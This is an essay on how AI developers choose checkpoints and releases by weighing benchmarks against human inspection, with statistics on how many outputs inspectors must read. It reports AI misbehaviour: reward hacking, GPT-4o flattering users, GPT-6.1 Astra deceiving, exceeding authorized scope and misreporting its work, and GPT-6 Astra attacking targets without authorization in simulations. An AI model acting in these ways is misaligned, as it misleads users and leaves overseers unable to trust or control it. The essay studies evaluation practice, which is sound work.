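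Reading the model's answers did turn up at least one problem. The researchers noticed "through qualitative analysis" that V3 had become worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme. They had trained V3 only on answers from V2, and suspected that the model was forgetting older skills. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier ones to the training data. They report, without figures, that this solved the problem. An average reward score could easily hide a loss like this, since few prompts ask for rhyming poems.

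### Choosing by benchmark

DeepSeek limited the problem by restricting how long the model trained on a reward it could exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reason step by step. The researchers used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics and code because they had seen models exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. Rules can't judge whether a general answer is helpful, so the researchers used a preference-based reward model for that, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage. They had found that more steps with this reward "may lead to reward hacking".

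DeepSeek used the riskiest reward only in the last 400 steps of the stage. This limits training on that reward, as early stopping would, while letting the rest of the training run longer. It leaves fewer problems for an inspector to catch, but someone still had to choose 400 steps, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how in its description of the stage.

The researchers also put people's preferences ahead of a benchmark in the same project. R1-Zero, a forerunner trained only on rule-based rewards, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning but still got correct answers. For R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

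The Allen Institute for AI chose a checkpoint on benchmark scores alone, at least by its stated criterion. The final training stage in *Tulu 3* (2024) used tasks with checkable answers. The researchers evaluated the model every 100 steps, or every 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For the 8-billion-parameter version, they picked the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. They also report gains on both benchmarks as final results. If they chose and reported on the same questions, those gains are probably slightly inflated, because a checkpoint can score highest partly by luck.

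*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) avoids that by using separate examples for choosing and testing. Its researchers compared six checkpoints on 150 development examples, fixed their choice, and only then tested it on 945 others. The choice was easy because one checkpoint led on all five measures. *Allspark* (2026) uses a written rule based on 384 development questions, with exact ties going to the earlier checkpoint. Neither procedure requires anyone to look at an output. Both come from research papers, though, where the aim is to compare methods fairly. A company releasing a chatbot also has to care about things that no development set covers, such as whether the chatbot is pleasant to talk to.

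### OpenAI's vibe checks

OpenAI gave a fuller account of a release decision after it withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the checks that a candidate model went through at the time before it reached ChatGPT's users:

- Offline evaluations tested the model on datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
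- In spot checks, which staff informally called "vibe checks", internal experts spent time using the model.
- Safety evaluations could block a release. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. OpenAI was extending them to hallucination and deception, but had used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.
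- Small A/B tests gave the model to a few users, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model.

Experienced model designers did the vibe checks. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and assessed whether the model's answers felt helpful, respectful and in line with the document's values. OpenAI describes this as partly a matter of "judgment and taste". The checks were meant to catch problems that the automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

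A brief this broad lets an expert notice a fault that nobody had thought to write a test for, but it also makes the result hard to interpret. If an expert reports no problem, the model may be fine, or the expert may never have raised the kind of topic it handles badly. A benchmark, by contrast, comes with a list of its questions. OpenAI says only that testers spent "significant time" with each new model, and doesn't give the number of testers or conversations or explain how testers recorded what they found.

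The vibe checks also started late in the process. OpenAI trained and tested many small changes separately, combined them into one updated model, and then evaluated that model for launch. The experts therefore judged a candidate that OpenAI had already selected, and the post doesn't explain how OpenAI picked it from the checkpoints of a training run. The experts couldn't veto a launch either. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give spot checks more weight and to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results looked good.

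### A documented selection: Agaram 2.5B

The most detailed account of a single selection is *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), which describes a small chat model for Tamil and English. That model and an unreleased earlier one cost about $13,900 in total for computing credits and paid services. The team trained the Agaram model to imitate example conversations and used no reward finetuning, so it had no proxy reward to exploit. They still had to choose among checkpoints with different strengths.

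In an early training run, one team had to choose which of three checkpoints to continue from, each saved after another pass over the data. The loss on held-out conversations was almost the same for all three. A language model acting as judge rated 52, 48 and 45 of 100 replies usable after the first, second and third pass. Kumaresan, a native Tamil speaker, then compared replies from the first and third passes on 30 prompts without knowing which was which, and preferred the third by 17 to 8, with 5 ties. The two results pointed in opposite directions, and either could easily have been chance. The team chose the third checkpoint, following Kumaresan's preference.

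For the final run of 1,029 steps, they wrote the selection rule in advance. A checkpoint was eligible only if it met these conditions, measured against an earlier model that the public had tried for four days:

1. Its translation score was no more than one point lower in either direction.
2. It passed every item in a set of questions about its own identity and a set of messages from people in distress.
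3. It was at least as good at calling tools, such as a search function.

Among the eligible checkpoints, the team would choose the earliest one whose chat score was within two points of the best. The chat score is the number of replies out of 100 that the judge found usable, averaged over three passes.

| Step | Chat score | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity and distress |
| 300 | 38.7 | Identity and distress |
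| 400 | 40.7 | Identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | Identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity |
| 700 | 46.0 | One identity item |
| 800 | 42.0 | The same item |
| 900 | 45.3 | The same item |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | The same item |
| 1,029 | 42.7 | The same item |

No checkpoint was eligible. From step 700 on, checkpoints failed only one item, in which a user falsely claims that the model had earlier said it was Gemma, a Google model. Every late checkpoint accepted the claim. The team waived this item, which made step 700 both the earliest eligible checkpoint and the one with the best remaining score. The released model still has this fault, which the team lists among its limitations.

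The waiver seems reasonable, since following the rule would have left them with nothing to release from this run. But they had to decide that this fault mattered less than the others, a judgment the rule didn't include. The rule did prevent a worse choice, step 200, which had the highest chat score but failed on the messages from people in distress.

The chat score was too noisy to separate the late checkpoints. When the same judge graded one fixed set of 100 replies four times, it rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. Kumaresan and colleagues therefore treat differences of up to about five points as unresolved, and the scores of the five late checkpoints differ by at most four. Averaging three passes reduces the noise, but the rule's two-point margin was still too small to measure reliably. A five-point margin would also have selected step 700, so the choice of checkpoint was unaffected.

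The team then checked step 700 against 108 messages from the public trial, which they had kept out of training. The earlier model had answered "hi" with a looping list of its own topics, and the new one no longer made this kind of mistake. But it answered some Tamil requests in English, and once replied in Tamil that it couldn't answer in Tamil. The team calls this manual assessment mixed, but an AI assistant did the side-by-side reading. People rated the model's replies only in the 30-prompt comparison from the early run, and no person rated the released model's replies at scale.

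In a final test, the judge compared step 700 with two earlier models on 100 prompts that no model had seen. Step 700's lead over each model was the share of judgments favouring step 700 minus the share favouring the other model. The plan required a lead of at least 10 points over both, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. Step 700 led the public-trial model by 30 points (interval 14.5 to 45.0) but led the other, an unreleased model from a three-pass run, by only 3 (−12.5 to 18.5). Kumaresan still chose step 700 for release, although it had failed the test.

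There was a good case for this choice, because the unreleased model was much worse at translating into Tamil (47.6 against 56.9) and translation was one of the model's main uses. But after a written rule, a waiver, a mixed reading and a failed test, one person made the final decision by weighing chat against translation.

### Why text is harder to inspect than pictures

A person can see in seconds that the colours in a grid of pictures have gone wrong, but has to read text from beginning to end. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a maximum answer length of 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) for most of R1-Zero's training. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading one answer of that length would take over an hour and a half. Most answers were much shorter, but even 2,000 tokens would take six minutes. The Agaram team used a language model as judge because they found that three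 people could not manage to read hundreds of replies for every checkpoint.

Reading the reply alone may not be enough either, because judging a summary also requires reading the original. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to write down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the Reddit post. This brought out ambiguities that the labelers might have missed if they had already known from the post what the summary was supposed to say.

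Many faults in text are also invisible without the right knowledge. Anyone can see that a person in a picture has three arms, but it takes a programmer to spot a subtle bug and a Tamil speaker to spot bad Tamil. In Agaram's public trial, even some ordinary users who knew Tamil gave a thumbs-up to fluent replies in wrong Tamil. Meta's human evaluation of *Llama 2* used about 4,000 prompts but none on coding or reasoning, two of the subjects where a wrong answer is hardest to recognize.

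Benchmarks play a larger part in choosing language models than in choosing image generators, perhaps because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, while no simple rule detects a badly drawn hand. People still judge what is hard to check automatically, including tone, and much of what OpenAI's experts were looking for was of this kind.

Some faults appear only over several turns of conversation. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model would follow an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" for a few turns, then stop. Meta's researchers found and fixed this, but their human raters scored only the last reply of each conversation. The researchers suggest that rating the whole experience would be more informative. Repetition in image generators is similarly visible only when someone compares several pictures, but a computer can produce those pictures unattended, while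 a realistic conversation needs someone to write each turn in response to the last.

### How common is this?

These accounts don't show how many developers choose a checkpoint by looking at outputs. Even if a paper mentions only benchmarks, the developers may still have spent days chatting with the model. The *Tulu 3* criterion names two benchmarks, but that doesn't rule out an informal look at the final candidates. Other training choices also go unreported. Lambert notes that DeepSeek-R1's training objective includes a KL penalty, while the report on Kimi K3, a more recent model, never mentions one. Lambert calls "quiet omission" the default among leading developers. Readers can't tell whether such a developer dropped the penalty or just didn't write about it.

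It is also hard to tell from a mention of inspection how much was done. Meta's researchers refer to qualitative analysis but don't give the number of poems or readers. OpenAI described its vibe checks publicly because an update had gone wrong, and a company whose updates go smoothly has less reason to explain its process.

The published record probably understates how much developers look at outputs, because an afternoon of trying out a model is harder to report in a table than a benchmark score. It may also overstate how strictly developers follow written rules. Kumaresan and colleagues list five departures from their own plans, including the waived item and the release after a failed test. Few developers publish such a list, so when a paper reports a rule and the checkpoint chosen under it, readers usually can't tell whether anyone made an exception.

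## What happened when inspectors and metrics disagreed?

In four published cases between 2019 and 2026, people found faults that the developers' metrics had missed. One fault ruined a research run, and a team at Hugging Face fixed another before release. The other two reached the public in OpenAI models, one after testers had raised concerns. In a fifth case, OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 after poor results in formal tests.

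### A sign error, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue text in a positive tone. They trained a reward model on labelers' judgments of sample continuations and used a KL penalty to keep the writing close to natural language. While reorganizing the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would like least.

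A flipped reward usually produces gibberish, probably because training maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, and reversing that total also rewards the model for moving away from natural language. But this bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out. The invented numbers below show the difference.

| Continuation | Reward | KL penalty | Correct total | Whole total flipped | With this bug |
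|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Offensive but fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 8 | −11 | 11 | −5 |

This bug gave the highest scores to fluent offensive text. The labelers correctly gave sexually explicit text very low ratings, as instructed, but the bug turned those ratings into very high rewards, so the model soon wrote nothing but explicit text, however innocent the prompt. If the whole total had been flipped instead, gibberish would have scored highest, and anyone who glanced at a sample would have seen that the run had failed.

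Ziegler and colleagues don't mention any metric that revealed the bug. The total that training maximized probably rose as usual, since the model was getting better at the task the faulty code defined.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to halt production. This would help only if labelers see fresh outputs during training. Labelers who do are well placed to notice a fault, but in this project they had no way to stop a run.

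### Missing system messages, 2025

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The fault here was in the supervised data, the example conversations that the model learned to imitate, not in a reward. The team used no reinforcement learning for the released model.

The team had written a new template for formatting conversations, with a slot for the system message, the standing instructions that tell a chat model how to behave. A bug in the data preparation code emptied this slot in every example, and the template filled it with a default message about a helpful assistant named SmolLM. In one example, a "vampire technologist" helps someone set up an iPhone. The training data included the vampire's answers but not the instruction to play a vampire, so the example couldn't teach the model to adopt the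 character described in a system message.

The benchmark results looked fine. But when the team chatted with the model and asked it to play characters such as a pirate, they found that it ignored the system message every time. It also tended to change character in the middle of a conversation, which makes sense for a model that had seen many characters but no instructions to adopt them.

The people who noticed the problem could also inspect the data, fix the code and retrain the model without asking anyone to delay a launch. Their first baseline runs had taken only 30 to 90 minutes on eight GPUs, so another attempt needed little compute.

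The bug had left system messages out of training. Fixing it didn't change the benchmark scores, so a stricter pass mark would not have caught the bug. Hugging Face now advises developers to "vibe-test" every model, even if the evaluations look fine.

After the release, the team experimented with reinforcement learning and found a fault that did come from a reward. SmolLM3 has one mode for long reasoning and another for quicker answers, and they trained the quicker mode on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward rose and the model did better on a separate mathematics test, but a graph showed that its answers had become much longer. When the team read them, they found that the model was now reasoning at length in the quicker mode too, often stopping to write "Wait" and check its work. The team added a penalty for long answers, which worked best with a limit of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens.

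### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

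A reward can be harmless at one weight and harmful at a slightly higher one. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

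Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. Users in the A/B test also seemed to like the model. But no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although OpenAI researchers had discussed the risk and were studying related problems.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and similar ratings had just become part of the reward. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery could do well on both. The test could show whether people liked the answers, but it wasn't an independent check on the reward, which also measured that.

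Some of the expert testers who did OpenAI's vibe checks said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from its evaluations and A/B tests, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the vibe checks.

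That is easier to say with hindsight. The A/B test also measured human opinion, so OpenAI was weighing the reactions of ordinary users against a vague complaint from a few experts. OpenAI had good reason to take the experts seriously, because they had spent longer with the model and knew how the company wanted it to behave, but they hadn't shown that anything was wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's system message to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

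Besides promising to give vibe checks more weight and to block launches over qualitative concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, OpenAI made these commitments:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better measure whether models follow its Model Spec.
- It would let volunteers try some models and give direct feedback before launch.
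- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promises about vibe checks and qualitative concerns address the decision that went wrong, but the company didn't specify how strong an impression must be to block a launch. If "slightly off" is enough, a few testers can stop almost any update. If it isn't, OpenAI could make the same decision again under the new policy.

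### The goblin habit, 2025–26

OpenAI's next documented case developed over several models and did much less harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The cause was a reward for Nerdy, one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage a playful style, but it also gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures.

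No evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked when ChatGPT began using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it had released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, which is understandable, because a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

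With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of ordinary responses. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next.

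OpenAI then looked for a cause in the training. Its coding agent, Codex, helped staff compare outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This made the reward a likely cause, though the percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as training continued, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy personality to the model's other answers. Later training could then reinforce it, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for it to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used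 to train GPT-5.5.

In March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. When employees began testing that model in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions and released the model. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

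The instruction was a reasonable fix for a harmless joke. It addressed the behavior without changing what the model had learned, so it would be a much weaker fix for a habit such as encouraging impulsive decisions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. It had held back some of its larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and it restarted one large run on 28 August. That run may or may not have produced GPT-6.1. No one has publicly linked the model's faults to a particular change in training.

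*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. But according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and one on reporting what it had done. So the disagreement this time was between measures of capability and measures of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

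The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers, who may have noticed the behaviour themselves or learned of it from the tests. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

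OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. By then, it had a more formal way to act on such concerns than in April 2025, when it used deception results mostly to track progress. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jackson agrees with the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company shouldn't have the final say, because it loses money and customers when it delays a model. A rival could also take advantage of the delay.

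A formal test still requires judgment, since someone has to choose what it covers and how good a result must be. Jackson points out that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. By cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI showed that it was willing to enforce its standard, but not that the standard was high enough.

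### Noticing, diagnosing and stopping

A fault can be easy to notice but hard to explain. An ordinary user can see that a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins, but only someone with access to the training data and rewards could trace the habit to Nerdy. OpenAI took about four months to do so. Its explanation of the GPT-4o failure, published four days after the rollback began, was an "early assessment" that several changes may have acted together.

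Developers would miss many early warnings if they ignored problems until testers could explain them. Developers can delay a release without knowing the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI could have kept the existing GPT-4o in place while it asked the testers what felt wrong and tried the update on people seeking personal advice. The delay would have had some downside, but much less than the public rollback.

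A developer who doesn't find the cause of a fault may train it into another model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Changing the system message can quickly hide a symptom, but the team building the next model still needs to know which reward or dataset to change.

The person who notices a fault often can't stop the run or the release. At Hugging Face, the same small team did everything, so they went back to the data after their model failed at a pirate impression. OpenAI's expert testers could only advise, and the labelers in 2019 couldn't even do that during a run. Letting any one labeler stop a run makes sense when the run is easy to restart. For a large model, it may be more practical to pause the run while someone senior looks at the samples than to cancel it.

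A test with a pass mark set in advance makes bad results harder to ignore under launch pressure, but developers can only write one for a fault someone has thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and few developers would have written one for goblins. Inspection is most useful for finding such faults the first time. Once people have described a fault clearly, developers can often write a test for it, as OpenAI promised to do for sycophancy, and inspectors can then look for other faults.

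### The false alarms that go unreported

These cases probably make inspectors look more reliable than they are. A company has a reason to investigate and publish when a released model goes wrong, but little to write about when testers object to a model that then works well. If the company delays a model because testers objected, nobody may learn whether it would have been fine.

Suppose testers object to 50 of a company's 200 updates, and 10 of those 50 turn out to be faulty. Another 5 faulty updates draw no objection. The company releases all 200 and publishes an account of each of the 15 failures. Readers can work out that the testers caught 10 of the 15, or two thirds. But they can't see the 40 false alarms, so they can't tell that only one in five objections was right, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to delay a launch.

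OpenAI reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and May 2025, but it doesn't say whether testers thought that more than one of them felt off. Ignoring the testers was a much worse mistake if they warned OpenAI only once than if they said the same about every update, which would have been some reason to discount the warning. Hugging Face writes that vibe-testing will uncover subtle data bugs "more often than not", but it gives only one detailed example and doesn't say how many tests found nothing.

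Faults that both people and metrics miss go unrecorded, so either could seem more reliable than they are. Informal checks also often go unreported, even when researchers rely on them. Ziegler and colleagues routinely rated their models' outputs because they trusted themselves to do it honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing the ratings and included only one set.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, the human judges misled the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize articles, guided by labelers' choices. The labelers strongly preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but a simple count of matching words showed that the model was mostly copying sentences. On news articles, 78% of its summaries began with the same three words as the article, compared with 5% of the human-written ones. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers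 had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is quick, and they had failed to detect this during data collection.

OpenAI's goblin investigation included a false alarm. After finding that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also part of the habit, the investigators checked "frog" and found that most of its uses were legitimate. They could settle this by reading the examples, but a complaint that a model "feels off" is much harder to disprove.

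Some disagreements also stay unresolved. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believed that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the user experience could still be better. The complaints may apply only to the version the testers used. Someone would have to repeat their tasks on both that version and the released one to find out.

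## How many outputs would someone have to look at?

A few outputs are enough to reveal a change that affects most of them. Finding a fault that occurs once in a hundred takes about 300 outputs, and confirming a slight preference for one checkpoint over another takes nearly 800 side-by-side comparisons. These numbers assume that the inspector recognizes every fault they see. Experiments suggest that people often miss things they rarely see, so real inspectors probably need to check more.

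### Finding a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of a model's outputs. A random output is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent outputs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, someone who reads 50 outputs has only a 39.5% chance of seeing it.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the inspector needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

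| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92.3% | 59 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

The last row matters for a widely used chatbot. If the chatbot gives a million answers a day, a fault in 0.1% of them will appear about 1,000 times a day, but an inspector who reads 50 answers before release has only a one in 20 chance of seeing it.

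If someone checks n outputs and finds no faults, the "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit of 3/n on how often a fault occurs, with 95% confidence. After 50 clean outputs, a fault could still affect up to 6% of outputs, and after 300, up to 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The formula assumes independent outputs. A grid of 100 prompts with four seeds each contains 400 images, but some faults, such as adding detail when the user asked for a plain sketch, depend almost entirely on the prompt. For those faults, the grid is closer to a sample of 100.

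Someone may also need to see more than one instance to recognize a fault. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The problem was how often ChatGPT used the word, and measuring that takes far more reading. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of the old model's answers, and the new model uses it 175% more often, the increase OpenAI found for "goblin". Someone would need about 9,600 answers from each model for an 80% chance of confirming the increase. A program can count a word in that many answers in seconds, but someone has to think of the word first.

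### When the fault is in one kind of output

Random sampling works poorly when most of the faults are in a small group of outputs. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses, so a random sample of 200 would include only about five from it. If a fault appears in a tenth of those responses and nowhere else, its overall frequency is 0.25%. Someone would have to read 1,197 randomly chosen responses for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, but only 29 if they were all drawn from the Nerdy personality.

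Stratified sampling means dividing outputs into groups, such as personalities, languages or topics, and taking a set number from each. With ten groups and 29 outputs from each, an inspector reads 290 outputs and has a 95% chance of catching any fault that affects a tenth of any one group. The method loses very little if the fault is spread evenly, because every output read is still a chance to see it. To estimate how common a fault is overall, the inspector has to weight each group's rate by its share of normal use. For example, a 10% rate in a group that makes up 2.5% of use adds only 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate.

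The inspector has to choose the groups in advance, though. Someone who divides outputs by language may still read very few from a particular personality.

In targeted sampling, an inspector looks only where they suspect a fault. To check for flattery, for example, they might write 50 prompts in which the user describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion. This is an efficient way to find the fault, but the results don't show how often users will encounter it.

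### Telling two checkpoints apart

Comparing two checkpoints takes more outputs than finding a common fault, because the better one still loses some comparisons. Suppose people would prefer the new checkpoint's output 55% of the time. Its win rate in a sample of n comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For 50 comparisons that is 7 percentage points, more than the 5-point lead over an even split that the inspector is trying to detect. The worse checkpoint would win more of the comparisons about one time in five.

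The number of comparisons needed can be worked out in three steps:

1. To rule out a tie at the usual 5% significance level, the observed win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.
2. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true win rate must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total.
3. If the true win rate is δ away from 50%, then 2.8 × 0.5/√n must equal δ, so n = (1.4/δ)².

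| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |
| 80% | 22 |

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same formula but requires a 90% chance of detection, which raises the number of comparisons needed at a 55% win rate to 1,051. The formula counts only comparisons in which the judge has a preference. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, an inspector needs about 980 to get 784 usable ones.

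Many published evaluations are much smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 analysis of statistical power in language research, found that most human evaluation designs used too few items or raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports a median of 100 generated texts per human evaluation. With 100 comparisons, a researcher can reliably detect a win rate only if it is about 64% or higher.

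For very different models, that may be enough. Lee examined 34 pairs of language models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. The median pair was 32 points from an even split, so 26 votes would have been enough to identify the preferred model. But six of the 34 were within 10 points of even, and these typically needed about 500. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, 14.2% of comparisons were that close. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are probably much closer than two models from different companies, so choosing between them will often require the larger numbers of votes in the table.

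An inspector can save effort by concentrating on the most revealing prompts when a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference between two models, because a small pilot can find them. Lee proved that this saves little when the difference is spread evenly over all kinds of prompt. Lee also argues that a fixed set of well-chosen prompts makes differences easier to detect, and found less variation between prompts on MT-Bench, a benchmark built that way, than on Chatbot Arena. But the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points against 32.1), so the advantage is not certain.

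If one person makes all the comparisons, their preferences may also differ from the average user's. Suppose the new checkpoint's win rate varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Someone who judges thousands of pairs will measure their own preference very precisely, but it will still typically be about 5 points from the average user's. Having more people judge can reduce that error.

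A similar calculation applies to automatic benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how many questions are needed to compare two models that answer the same ones, and uses a three-point difference as its example. If one checkpoint gets 50% right and the other 53%, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions, detecting the difference takes about 1,700 questions. If each checkpoint got separate questions, it would take about 4,300 per checkpoint. Human inspectors can also detect a difference from fewer outputs when both checkpoints get the same prompts.

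Developers can also stop an evaluation as soon as the answer is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) tried this on pairs of leading models and found that pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically still needed the full benchmark. An inspector who checks for significance after every comparison and stops at the first positive result needs a test that allows for repeated looks, because each extra look is another chance to get a positive result by luck.

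### The best of ten

Luck inflates the winner's score more when there are more checkpoints to choose from. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the current model, and an inspector compares each with it 50 times. Each observed win rate has a standard error of 7.1 points. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate of 50%, so the winner will seem to beat the current model 61% to 39%. With 500 comparisons each, the winner would still look 3.4 points better than it is.

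Choosing the highest score is still better than choosing at random. If one of the ten has a true win rate of 55% and the rest are at 50%, the best one will get the highest score about a quarter of the time with 50 comparisons each, compared with a tenth of the time for a random choice. But the inspector should compare the winner with the current model again, on new prompts, before quoting a score for it.

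### The hours it takes

A researcher who saves 20 checkpoints and uses each to generate images from 100 prompts, with four seeds per prompt, has 8,000 images to look at. At three seconds per image, that takes 6.7 hours, which is possible for an important release but much less practical for every run in a project. Three seconds is also barely enough time to check details such as the number of legs on an octopus.

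Text takes far longer to check. If each of the 20 checkpoints answers each of the 100 prompts once, there are 2,000 answers to read. At six minutes per 2,000-token answer, that would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. The 784 comparisons needed to confirm a 55% win rate would take another 157 hours if each involved two answers of that length.

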